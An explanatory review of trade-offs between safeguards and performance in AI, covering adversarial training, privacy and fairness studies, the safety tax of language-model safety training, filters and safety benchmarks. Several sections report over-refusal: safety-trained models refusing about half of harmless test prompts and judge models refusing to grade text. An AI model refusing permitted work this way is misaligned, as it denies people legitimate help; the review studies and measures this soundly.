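An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, such as a scan with a few pixels changed in a way no doctor would notice. In *adversarial training*, developers search for the small change to each training case that most increases the model's error, then train the model on the altered version. Cresswell writes that this seems to inevitably lower performance on unaltered inputs.

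One reason is that a model cannot always be both stable and correct. Suppose a healthy patient has a blood value of 5.0 and an ill patient 5.2, and the model's answer for each must stay the same when the value changes by up to 0.15. Either value could then become 5.1, so the model has to give both patients the same answer and will be wrong about one of them. This loss of accuracy is easier to justify for a spam filter, whose inputs people tamper with every day, than for a hospital whose scans come straight from its own machines.

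Choosing a different type of model may improve robustness with less loss of accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared four types on eight datasets, including credit, income and medical records. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had the highest accuracy on seven of the eight and was usually among the hardest to fool. However, the researchers measured robustness on only 20 records per run.

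Explaining a model with a tool such as LIME does not reduce its accuracy, because the tool leaves the finished model alone. But the explanations can misrepresent what the model does, and Cresswell cites research in which LIME's ranking of the inputs changed with the random samples it used. The hospital could avoid this by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard that gives points for age and smoking. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) repeats the usual worry that more explainable models tend to be less accurate.

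The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this for tabular data, where columns have meaningful headings such as age or blood pressure. She argues that a carefully built interpretable model often matches a complex one. Many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Her argument is harder to apply to images, where a single pixel means nothing.

Singh and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is fairly easy to read, had relatively poor accuracy, and LIME's explanations were usually most faithful for it. But it often did well on what the researchers call balanced accuracy, while gradient boosting was usually among the worst. The standard formula for balanced accuracy averages the shares of actual positive and negative cases that a model classifies correctly, but their printed formula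 averages the shares of its positive and negative predictions that are correct.

These results don't refute Rudin's claim, which is about interpretable models that someone has worked hard on, because the study used standard ones. The hospital could test the claim by giving a team a month to build the best scorecard it can, then comparing how many ill patients the scorecard and the existing model find at the same number of false alarms.

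### Experiments on several qualities at once

In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained models on four datasets to classify faces by gender. They changed the training to improve one or two qualities and measured the effect on the others.

| Change to the training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Accuracy, fairness, explainability |
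| Fairness methods | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Explainability, robustness, and fairness in the other models |
| Local gradient alignment, which keeps explanations stable under small changes | Explainability, robustness | Accuracy, fairness, privacy |
| Data augmentation | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

Data augmentation had the fewest side effects, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that it often improves fairness and accuracy together. A team could reasonably try it first. In the worst of many configurations, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, according to Stanford HAI. If a model classifies equal numbers of men and women, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 57% leaves it not much better than random guessing.

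In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how several hospitals can train one model without pooling their records. In *federated learning*, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The researchers simulated this with 50 participants and four datasets, including one of 4,320 brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

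Stanford HAI reports that stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy on the scans by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data fared worse, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Stanford HAI does not make clear whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. A hospital that had missed 15% of cases before would now miss about 18% if the increase is relative, or about 36% if it is in percentage points.

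The study's design made a large loss likely. An even split would give each participant about 86 scans, and only five participants contributed to each round, so there was little data to average out the noise. VaultGemma's developers averaged over half a million passages at every step. Wasif and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate for a model without privacy and reused them for the private ones. Private training often needs different settings, so part of the 14.8-point loss may come from poor tuning.

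The fraud dataset has the opposite problem, because a loss in performance hardly changes accuracy there. Only 0.172% of the transactions are fraudulent, so a model that never reports fraud is still 99.8% accurate.

Wasif and colleagues found that two encryption methods kept accuracy and fairness more stable than differential privacy did. Homomorphic encryption lets the server combine the hospitals' changes without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation splits each change into pieces so that nobody sees the whole. According to Stanford HAI, these methods take two to three times the computing power. They hide what each hospital sends during training, but someone who queries the finished model can still try a membership inference attack. A hospital worried about both risks would need encryption and differential privacy together.

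### When guessing beats the safeguarded model

*FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that shows decision-makers the available combinations of accuracy, privacy and fairness and lets them choose. One test used the Adult dataset, American census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary models were 80% accurate on average, and enforcing privacy and fairness together reduced this to 51%.

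In Singh and colleagues' main sample of the same dataset, 25.3% of people earn more than $50,000, so a program that always answers "no" would be right about 75% of the time. It would also treat every group alike and reveal practically nothing about any individual. Privacy and fairness together therefore require a loss of at most about five percentage points of accuracy here, not 29. The program is useless, but a safeguarded model that scores 24 points below it is far from the Pareto frontier.

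The two safeguards unavoidably reduce accuracy, but something else must explain the rest of the loss. The private models may have had poor settings, or the fairness tool may have optimized for something other than plain accuracy, as in Narla's tests. With privacy alone, accuracy on the same data was between 54% and 68%. The 68% came at an ε of 10, which is so loose that the noise should have done little damage, yet always answering "no" would have been more accurate.

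The paper's other figures do not fit with these. In a later test on the Adult data, a model with an ε of 1 and a strict fairness limit was 82% accurate, compared with 80% without any safeguards. On COMPAS, private models scored 81% to 86%, while the baseline scored 76%. Sanchez and colleagues do not explain these differences. Anyone who cites the fall from 80% to 51% as the accuracy lost to responsible AI should first compare it with the results of a constant guess and a separately tuned private model.

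### The case for testing everything together

Cresswell mainly argues that developers should test all the relevant qualities whenever they change a model. He considers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to express uncertainty, and gives examples of each one harming each of the others, 20 combinations in all. For example, in one study he cites, all six of the tested defences against adversarial examples made membership inference attacks more successful.

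He illustrates the danger with an imaginary bank. One team approves a credit model's fairness, another approves its robustness, and a third then asks for better privacy. The developers retrain the model with DP-SGD, nobody repeats the fairness test, and the bank starts turning down financially secure women. The same could happen at the hospital, because retraining its model for privacy would change every patient's risk score, and the threshold that equalised miss rates before might no longer do so.

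Cresswell answers three objections. The first is that each safeguard makes models less useful. He replies that an accurate model is useless if the law forbids its release. This reply justifies meeting legal requirements, but not exceeding them at the expense of accuracy. The second objection is that some conflicts between qualities cannot be resolved. Cresswell agrees, and asks developers to rank the qualities with users and the people affected before they build anything. Finally, critics may find the whole programme unrealistic. He replies that developers can set priorities and watch for side effects without perfecting every quality at once.

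This is sensible advice, and repeating an automated test takes little effort. But Cresswell deliberately collected harmful interactions, so his list shows that they happen but can't show how common or severe they are. He also mentions some contrary evidence, including a study in which carefully chosen changes improved both fairness and robustness.

The experiments don't show how large these trade-offs would be in other systems either. Wasif and colleagues call their study large-scale in its published version, but its only medical data are the 4,320 scans. Stanford HAI point out that such studies focus on specific tasks, not general-purpose systems. A bank may learn from face-classification results that privacy safeguards can harm fairness, but it can't tell from them how much accuracy its own credit model would lose.

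Small test sets also make joint testing unreliable. The hospital's fairness test fails about one in five models with equal miss rates by chance alone. If the hospital ran five independent tests with that error rate after every change, a model with nothing wrong would fail at least one about two times in three. Developers would soon learn to ignore the failures. The hospital would do better to begin with the two or three qualities it ranks highest and collect data on enough patients to test those properly.

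## What safety training and filters cost language models

The hospital's screening model can only produce risk scores, but a language model will attempt almost any written request, including one for help with a crime. Developers therefore train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. These safeguards can weaken a model's reasoning, make it refuse harmless requests, and make it slower or more expensive to run. Developers may also remove a skill on purpose because criminals could use it.

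### The safety tax

Safety training adjusts the same parameters that store everything else a model has learned, so it can damage unrelated abilities. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the *safety tax* as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, such as mathematics and programming:

safety tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after safety training)

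A model that scores 65.5% before and 64.8% after has a tax of 0.7 percentage points. If its score rises, the tax is zero.

Counting gains as zero can make the average loss misleading. Suppose safety training has no real effect on reasoning, but chance typically moves each measured score up or down by 2 points. Half the models will show a loss and the rest will count as zero, so the average loss across all the models will be about 0.8 points. Researchers who compare several models should report the gains as well.

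In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether training a model to be helpful and harmless makes it weaker than the raw model, a loss known as an "alignment tax". The next year, OpenAI researchers found that training GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers lowered its scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced the loss. Anthropic researchers then found that this kind of training weakened small models but improved larger ones on some tests, which suggested that the problem might disappear as models grew.

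In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that safety training made *reasoning models* safer but worse at reasoning. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

The training examples may cause part of the safety tax. Developers usually take examples of safe behaviour from another model or have people write them, so the text differs from what the model being trained would write. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mismatch causes the tax. They had s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, restate each safety example in its own words, and then trained it on the restated versions.

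Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the results after training on three sets of safety examples.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, restated | Safety, original wording | Safety, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
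| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Restating the examples raised reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percentage points for DirectRefusal and 21.2 for R1-ACT, but only 3.4 for STAR-1. In every case, the model's reasoning accuracy was still 9 to 16 points lower than before safety training. On a larger 32-billion-parameter model, restating the DirectRefusal examples reduced the loss in reasoning accuracy from 21.4 points to 8.3. It also lowered that model's safety score on WildJailbreak, a test that includes requests written to get around safety training, from 91.6% to 82.0%.

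Some of the drop in scores may come from missing answers. Most questions in MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. After training on the original R1-ACT examples, the model scored 4.3%. Lost knowledge alone wouldn't push the score that far below guessing, so the model must often have refused, reached the limit of 5,000 tokens per question, or answered in a form that the grader couldn't read.

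Xie and colleagues also measured how closely the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems resembled the original model's. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 without restating any, the resemblance weakened and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they then kept the number at 600 and restated a growing share of the examples, the resemblance strengthened and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both 16.4% and 29.0% seem to be the accuracy after training on 600 examples with none restated, so results may vary a lot between runs.

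The experiment with restated examples is good evidence that the examples' wording matters, but weaker evidence that it has to match the model's own style, because restating can change other things. The DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed line of reasoning, and training on them may teach a model to think briefly about everything. Restating them probably makes the reasoning longer and more varied. That would explain why STAR-1, whose examples already reason at some length, gained so little from restating. Researchers could check by having a different model restate the examples at the same length. If accuracy recovered just as much, matching the model's own style would not explain the recovery.

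### Removing the conflict from each training step

Sun and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the data. At each step, they calculate one gradient that would make the model safer and another that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning. With s for the safety gradient and r for the reasoning gradient, the correction is:

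corrected s = s − (s·r / r·r) × r, whenever s·r is negative

Here s·r is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first would improve reasoning, so r = (1, 0), and safety training would change the two parameters by s = (−3, 4). Then s·r is −3, and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 4). Safety training still raises the second parameter but no longer lowers the first.

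Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first-order approximation, the corrected safety step never reduces the reasoning score. Small losses can still build up because real training steps are not infinitely small. The protection also depends on which reasoning problems are used to calculate r. If none of them involve history, the model may still lose some of its knowledge of history.

The researchers tested the method on three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 and on the full model, which has 671 billion parameters. The average for the smaller models combines two mathematics tests, two programming tests and one general knowledge test.

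| Parameters | Safety score, before and after | Reasoning and knowledge, before and after | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 0.7 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 0 |
| 671 billion | 94.6 → 98.8 (one test) | 86.6 → 85.3 (knowledge only) | 1.3 |

(The paper prints 65.8 for the 14-billion model's first safety score, but the results it averages give 60.8.)

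These are small losses for large gains in safety, but Sun and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the method effectively eliminates the tax. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one programming test, although its average hardly changed. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.5 points, but solving one more problem on a 30-problem mathematics test added 0.7 points to that average. Without that problem, the average would have fallen slightly.

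Comparing the trained model with the original also understates the performance lost to safety training. The method trains the model on reasoning problems alongside the safety examples, so the model gets extra reasoning practice. If the practice adds 3 points and the safety examples remove 3, the measured loss is zero, even though the practice alone would have produced a model 3 points better. A fairer comparison would use a copy of the original model given the same reasoning practice without the safety examples.

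### Whether safety has to reduce reasoning

Models with similar safety scores lost different amounts of reasoning accuracy, which suggests that the tax doesn't come from safety itself. Every version of s1.1-7B in the table had a safety score above 96%, but the tax ranged from 9 to 39 points. In another run, Xie and colleagues left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones on the restated examples. The safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%.

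A model can also lose reasoning ability without becoming safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of safety training on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, lowered the model's accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 93.0% to 88.0%, yet the model still responded unsafely to about 15% of harmful requests. The researchers' own method reduced that share from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved only one fewer problem.

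Their method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each one for safety and helpfulness, and moves the model towards the best-scoring ones. It also pulls the model back towards its starting parameters. Without that pull, the model gave unsafe responses more often (13.8%) and had lower accuracy (91.5%), so staying close to the original seems to have helped with both. The comparison with GRPO is less clear because the two methods used different training examples, and the researchers trained each version only once.

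Other evidence suggests a real conflict between reasoning and refusing. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at four sizes with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Each model's parameters were the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% in one with 8 billion. The smaller model's increase is statistically significant, but the larger one's might be due to chance. Reasoning may strengthen a model's tendency to complete tasks, including harmful ones. Safety training for reasoning models has to counteract this, but that need not make them worse at mathematics.

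Most of the performance loss in these experiments therefore came from the training method. Ordinary training on safety examples loses much more performance than necessary for the safety it gains. Better methods reduced the average loss to about a point or less in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The only result for a much larger model includes one knowledge test and no tests of mathematics or programming. All these models are openly available and weaker than today's leading ones. The companies that build the leading models could show how safety training affects their reasoning by publishing scores from just before and just after it.

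### Refusing harmless requests

A model with no safety tax can still be annoying to use. If a nurse asks how much paracetamol would poison a child, the model might refuse because the question mentions poisoning. This is *over-refusal*, and tests of mathematics and programming can't detect it because their questions don't sound dangerous.

XSTest measures wrongful refusals with 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless but sound dangerous and 200 are similar prompts that a model should refuse. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a harmless prompt that asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will wrongly refuse. The harmful prompts are necessary because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

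The line between the two kinds isn't always obvious. Kaiyom and colleagues' example of a harmful prompt comes from someone who says they have lost the keys to their truck and want to start it anyway. A thief might write that, but so might the owner. Some refusals that XSTest counts as correct would therefore look like over-refusal to a user with a legitimate reason for asking.

Safety training can make a model refuse many harmless requests. Before this training, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless XSTest prompts that Xie and colleagues gave it. After training on about 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, it answered only 49.8%, and training on just ten examples reduced the figure to 51.8%. The ten examples also raised its safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, so a model can score high on safety mainly because it has learned to refuse.

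The R1-ACT examples, which teach the model to assess whether a request is harmful before it decides how to respond, did less damage. A model trained on all 959 examples still answered 81.2% of the harmless prompts. With only ten examples, all of them harmful, it answered 43.8%. A model apparently needs to see requests that it should answer as well as ones that it should refuse.

Sun and colleagues tested this by adding prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless to the training data for their 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over three tests of over-refusal and two tests of safety.

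| Version of the model | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| Trained with SafeChain, another method | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| Trained with SAVeR², without the extra prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| Trained with SAVeR², with the extra prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The extra prompts more than halved over-refusal and lowered the safety score by about 3 points, which most users would probably consider a worthwhile tradeoff. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as it did before safety training. Real users would see fewer refusals, because the test prompts were chosen to provoke them.

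The safety scores in Sun and colleagues' main results match those of the version without the extra prompts, so the 0.7-point tax seems to have been measured on the model that refused 47.7% of these harmless requests. The researchers would need to report reasoning scores for the other version to show that it combines low over-refusal with a low tax.

### Computing and delay from filters

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks requests, answers or both and blocks dangerous ones. It doesn't change the main model's parameters, so it causes no safety tax, but running it costs money.

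Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that filtering added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of users' requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. A redesign of the filters, published in January 2026, needed about 1% extra computing and refused 0.05% of requests.

The saving came mainly from checking in two stages. A check that needs very little computing runs on every conversation, and a more thorough one runs only on those that seem suspicious. For example, if the first check adds 0.5% to the computing for every conversation, and the second adds 25% for the 2% of conversations that need it, the average increase is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1%.

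Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block more harmless requests than there are dangerous ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 0.38% of the others, it blocks about 38 harmless requests for each dangerous one it receives. At 0.05%, it blocks about five. Some of those five may come from people with a good reason to ask about dangerous subjects, such as doctors and security researchers.

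How long users wait depends on what the filter reads and when. It can read a request while the model begins its answer, which adds little delay. If it has to read the whole answer before the user sees any of it, a reply that takes 20 seconds to write appears only after 20 seconds. Checking the text as the model writes it avoids most of the wait, but the user may read the start of a dangerous answer before the filter stops it.

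Over-refusal can also make a language model unreliable as a filter, because the model may refuse to assess the text it is supposed to block. Kaiyom and colleagues asked several language models to judge whether other models' answers were harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a usable judgement for only 72.8% of one weak model's answers, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text. They also cite a study in which GPT-4o refused 2% of requests to label toxic content, compared with 22.5% for a Claude model and 51.9% for a Gemini model.

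### Removing a dangerous skill

Filters offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then run the model without the filters. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, instead curbed the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports growing fears at the time that AI could "turbocharge hacking".

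Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%.

This loss isn't a safety tax under Sun and colleagues' definition, which covers only harmless problems. Moonshot wanted the score to fall, so it would be wrong to count the 9.5-point drop itself as a drawback. But people who defend computer systems need some of the same skills. A security team may write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and persuade a manager to fix it. If the model can no longer help, the defenders lose that help and the attackers may switch to another model.

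Moonshot could separate the safeguard's intended effect from unwanted losses by testing both versions of the model, with and without the cyberattack material, on three sets of tasks. Lower scores on tasks that only attackers need would mean that the safeguard worked. Lower scores on ordinary programming would be a loss with no safety benefit. Lower scores on tasks that attackers and defenders share, such as proving that a flaw is real, would be partly a benefit and partly a loss.

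Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's announcement consists mostly of benchmark gains. The new model also had much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, so it could score higher on programming and still be worse at it than it would have been with the cyberattack material.

It is also unclear how much safety Moonshot gained. The share of hacking tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still completed about four in five, far more than its predecessor. The change could matter a lot if the tasks it now fails are the ones that let an attacker break into a hospital, but little if they are minor. Maier notes that Moonshot had not released the weights at launch but promised them by 4 November. Once they are public, someone could also retrain the model on cyberattack material. Outsiders could then measure how much retraining that takes, but they couldn't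 check the original 90.5% without the earlier version of the model.

### Why one safety score can mislead

Language models have no single ranking, because a model can lead on one quality and come near the bottom on another. Stanford HAI describes an example from 2024, when Cecchini and colleagues scored 11 models on robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic text. GPT-4 led on robustness (0.91 out of 1) and accuracy (0.67), but the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic text (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic text.

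These models are long out of date, but the reason for the pattern still applies. Training a model to refuse more requests raises its score on a toxicity test without making it more accurate. If the test contains only toxic prompts, a model that refuses everything will beat one that can tell good requests from bad. The safety tests discussed earlier have the opposite problem, because their scores mostly track general ability.

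HELM Safety, a benchmark run by Stanford University researchers, averages five equally weighted tests: BBQ for social bias, XSTest, and three that mainly reward a model for not giving harmful answers. A model that answered the bias questions well and refused everything else would be useless, but it would still average 0.88, with scores of about 0.97 on BBQ, 0.44 on XSTest and 1 on the other three.

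Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 across five safety tests. One of these tests, HarmBench, contains requests for help with things like fraud and harassment. Similar averages can hide large differences. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published separate test results for six models.

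| Model | Average | HarmBench | The other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 |

Almost all the variation comes from HarmBench. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 0.33 on HarmBench but by only 0.07 in their average scores, because averaging five tests divides a difference on any one of them by five. Someone choosing between these two models would learn much more from the HarmBench column than from the average.

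Even the separate scores do little to distinguish the very best models. SimpleSafetyTests, another of the five, has 100 prompts, so a difference of 0.01 in the HELM average could come from five of them. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, part of a collection of test results for 81 models, marks that test as saturated, and its *HarmBench* page does the same for HarmBench. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that whether a test is saturated depends on the models being compared. HarmBench clearly separated Grok 4 from GPT-5 but may not separate two current leaders.

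Deliberate attacks can reveal differences between models that ordinary prompts do not. The original HarmBench disguised its harmful requests with 16 attack methods, whereas HELM Safety sends them directly. When Kaiyom and colleagues added text designed to break down a model's refusals, the scores of nine models fell by 26% on average, and some models changed rank. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the direct requests (0.91 to 0.85) but lower under attack (0.63 to 0.77).

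## How safeguards and performance are weighed in a decision

HELM Safety weights its five tests equally, so a model can make up for a poor result on one with good results on the others. Anyone choosing between a more capable model and a safer one has to decide whether better performance may likewise make up for weaker safety. A decision rule that allows this is *compensatory*, and one that forbids it is *non-compensatory*.

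Suppose a company can release one of two models. Model A scores 0.95 on performance and 0.70 on safety, while model B scores 0.80 and 0.90. Each scores higher than the other on one quality, so both are on the Pareto frontier, and the company needs a further rule to choose between them.

| Rule | How it works | Choice | Can performance make up for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add them | Depends on the weights | Always, at a fixed rate |
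| Minimum threshold (gate) | Reject any model with a safety score below 0.80 | B | Not below the threshold |
| Strict priority | Take the safest model and use performance only to break ties | B | Never |
| Best performance within a limit on harm | Take the most capable model with a safety score of at least 0.80 | B | Only above the limit, where extra safety counts for nothing |
| Frontier without a single score | Show both models and their scores | None | Whoever decides must judge |

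### The weighted sum

If performance has weight w and safety has the rest, each model's score is:

score = w × performance + (1 − w) × safety

The weighted score is 0.70 + 0.25w for A and 0.90 − 0.10w for B, where w is the weight on performance, so A scores higher only if w is more than about 0.57. With equal weights, B scores 0.850 and A scores 0.825. With 60% of the weight on performance, A scores 0.850 and B scores 0.840.

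The rule assumes that a company can exchange safety for performance at a fixed rate. At the break-even weight, a three-point gain in performance offsets a four-point loss in safety, whether safety falls from 0.99 to 0.95 or from 0.54 to 0.50. A wins if performance gets 60% of the weight and B wins if it gets 55%, but few companies could explain why they chose one weight over the other.

The weights also mean little until someone sets the scales. A common method gives the worst option on each quality 0 and the best 1. A then scores 1 on performance and 0 on safety, B scores the reverse, and A wins only if performance gets more than 50% of the weight. Suppose the comparison also includes a third model, with raw scores of 0.75 on performance and 0.10 on safety. Nobody would choose it, but its low safety score widens the safety scale. A's rescaled safety score rises from 0 to 0.75, and A now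 wins if performance gets more than 25% of the weight. A company that gave performance 40% would switch from B to A just because the third model was included.

### Gates and limits

Requiring a safety score of at least 0.80 rules out A, whatever the weights. This makes sense if the company believes that no gain in performance could justify a score below 0.80, for example because the people at risk never agreed to that trade-off.

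With a threshold of 0.80, a model that scores 0.79 fails and one that scores 0.80 passes, although the difference may be due to chance. Suppose the score is the share of 500 test prompts that a model handles safely. A model whose true rate is 0.78 will pass about 15% of the time. If its developer tests it on five fresh sets of prompts and reports the best result, it will pass more than half the time. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 0.80, the company could fix the number of attempts beforehand and require a score of about 0.83.

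A gate also doesn't rank the models that pass. A common solution is to choose the best performer among them, which maximises performance within a limit on harm. The hospital, for example, could choose the model with the fewest false alarms among those that miss at most 15% of ill patients in either group. Its original screening model exceeds that limit, but the version with a lower threshold for group B meets it. That version finds 15 more ill patients than the original and raises 95 more false alarms.

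The hospital is therefore accepting about six false alarms for each extra patient it finds. The limit sets this ratio implicitly, so the hospital should calculate it before adopting the limit. If tightening the limit from 15% to 10% would add 40 false alarms for each further patient found, the hospital might reasonably keep it at 15%.

Another weakness of limits is that the company gets no credit for exceeding them. A model that scored 0.81 on performance and 0.80 on safety would beat B by one point of performance, despite scoring ten points lower on safety.

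### Strict priority

A company that puts safety strictly first would choose B over A. It would also have to choose a model with 0.30 on performance and 0.91 on safety over B, losing most of the model's usefulness for a 0.01 gain in safety. Putting performance strictly first can likewise justify any amount of harm for a tiny improvement in accuracy.

An obvious repair is to treat small differences in safety as ties. Suppose the company ignores differences below 0.05 and has three models:

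| Model | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.88 |

X beats Y, because their safety scores count as tied and X performs better. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because Z's safety score is better by 0.08. If the company compares the models two at a time, its choice depends on which pair it compares first.

### Showing the options

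The company could instead show decision-makers every model on the frontier and what they would give up by choosing each one. This assumes only that more performance and more safety are both good.

It can also reveal compromises that a weighted sum would hide. A model C that scores 0.87 on performance and 0.79 on safety lies between A and B on both. A weighted sum would never select C, because either A or B has a higher total at every weight. A manager who found A too dangerous and B too weak might still prefer C.

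The drawback is that someone still has to choose from the list of options, which can be long. If 20 models have random, unrelated scores on two qualities, about four of them will be on the frontier on average. With five qualities, about 14 will be. Whoever makes the choice may not record the reasons for it.

### The Moral Check Index

The framework that Amin and colleagues propose alongside their review combines a gate with a weighted sum. They call the result the Moral Check Index (MCI):

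MCI = G × (0.35 × foresight + 0.35 × justification + 0.30 × monitoring)

The three scores run from 0 to 100. Foresight measures how well the developers predicted what might go wrong, justification measures whether they can trace each technical limit to a documented value, and monitoring measures whether they are ready to detect and reverse problems after release. G is 1 if the model passes every critical safety test, such as a test of whether it helps people make biological hazards. If the model fails any of these tests, G is 0 and so is the index. A model needs an index of at least 80 for release. In the worked example, scores of 82, 88 and 79 give an index of 83.2 if the model has no critical failures.

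The gate does stop a company from making up for a dangerous failure with good documentation. The other three scores can still make up for one another. Each has its own minimum of 75 in the worked example, so a project with 75, 100 and 75 passes with 83.75, while a project with 79 on all three fails. (Another table in the paper sets the minimum for justification at 80, which leaves the status of a project with 78 unclear.)

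Some of the requirements are also easier to meet than they look. For foresight, the developers' forecasts of serious hazards must have a Brier score of 0.25 or lower. Someone who knew nothing about the model could meet this requirement by giving every hazard a 50% chance, which would score exactly 0.25. Another rule is that a model may not fail any critical test, and how hard this is to meet depends on how much testing the company does. A model that fails on one in 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. A company could improve its chances by testing less, so the rule needs a fixed number of prompts.

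Performance does not appear in the formula, so the index can't show how much performance is worth giving up for a safeguard. A company could use the index to set a limit on harm and release the most capable model that meets it.

The score of 83.2 is a made-up example, not a real model's result. Amin and colleagues do not test whether two auditors would score the same project alike, or whether models that score above 80 do less harm than those that score below it. They acknowledge that the weights are value choices each sector would have to make for itself, and that small start-ups might struggle with the administrative work.

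### Six conditions for overriding a principle

A formula is most useful to a company that already knows how much weight to give each quality. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for developers who don't know this. They compare five approaches. The crudest is to let one quality dominate, perhaps because it is the cheapest to achieve, which they consider close to ethics washing. Another is a weighted sum, but they warn that a value such as equality is hard to express as a precise number.

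A third approach is to map how each design choice affects each quality. In one example, a bank is building software that recognises customers by voice. Adding pictures of customers' faces raises accuracy by 10% but requires more personal data. Switching to a deep neural network raises accuracy by 5% but makes decisions harder to explain. Seeing these effects early lets the bank decide whether it needs the extra accuracy. If it does, a fourth approach is to accept the loss of privacy and reduce the danger with extra security for the pictures.

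Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every organisation. They recommend looking for conflicts at the start of a project, then setting priorities or weights, then recording the reasons, for which they borrow six conditions from medical ethics. The table applies these conditions to the hospital, which gave up equal false alarm rates to equalise miss rates.

| Condition | The lower threshold for group B |
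|---|---|
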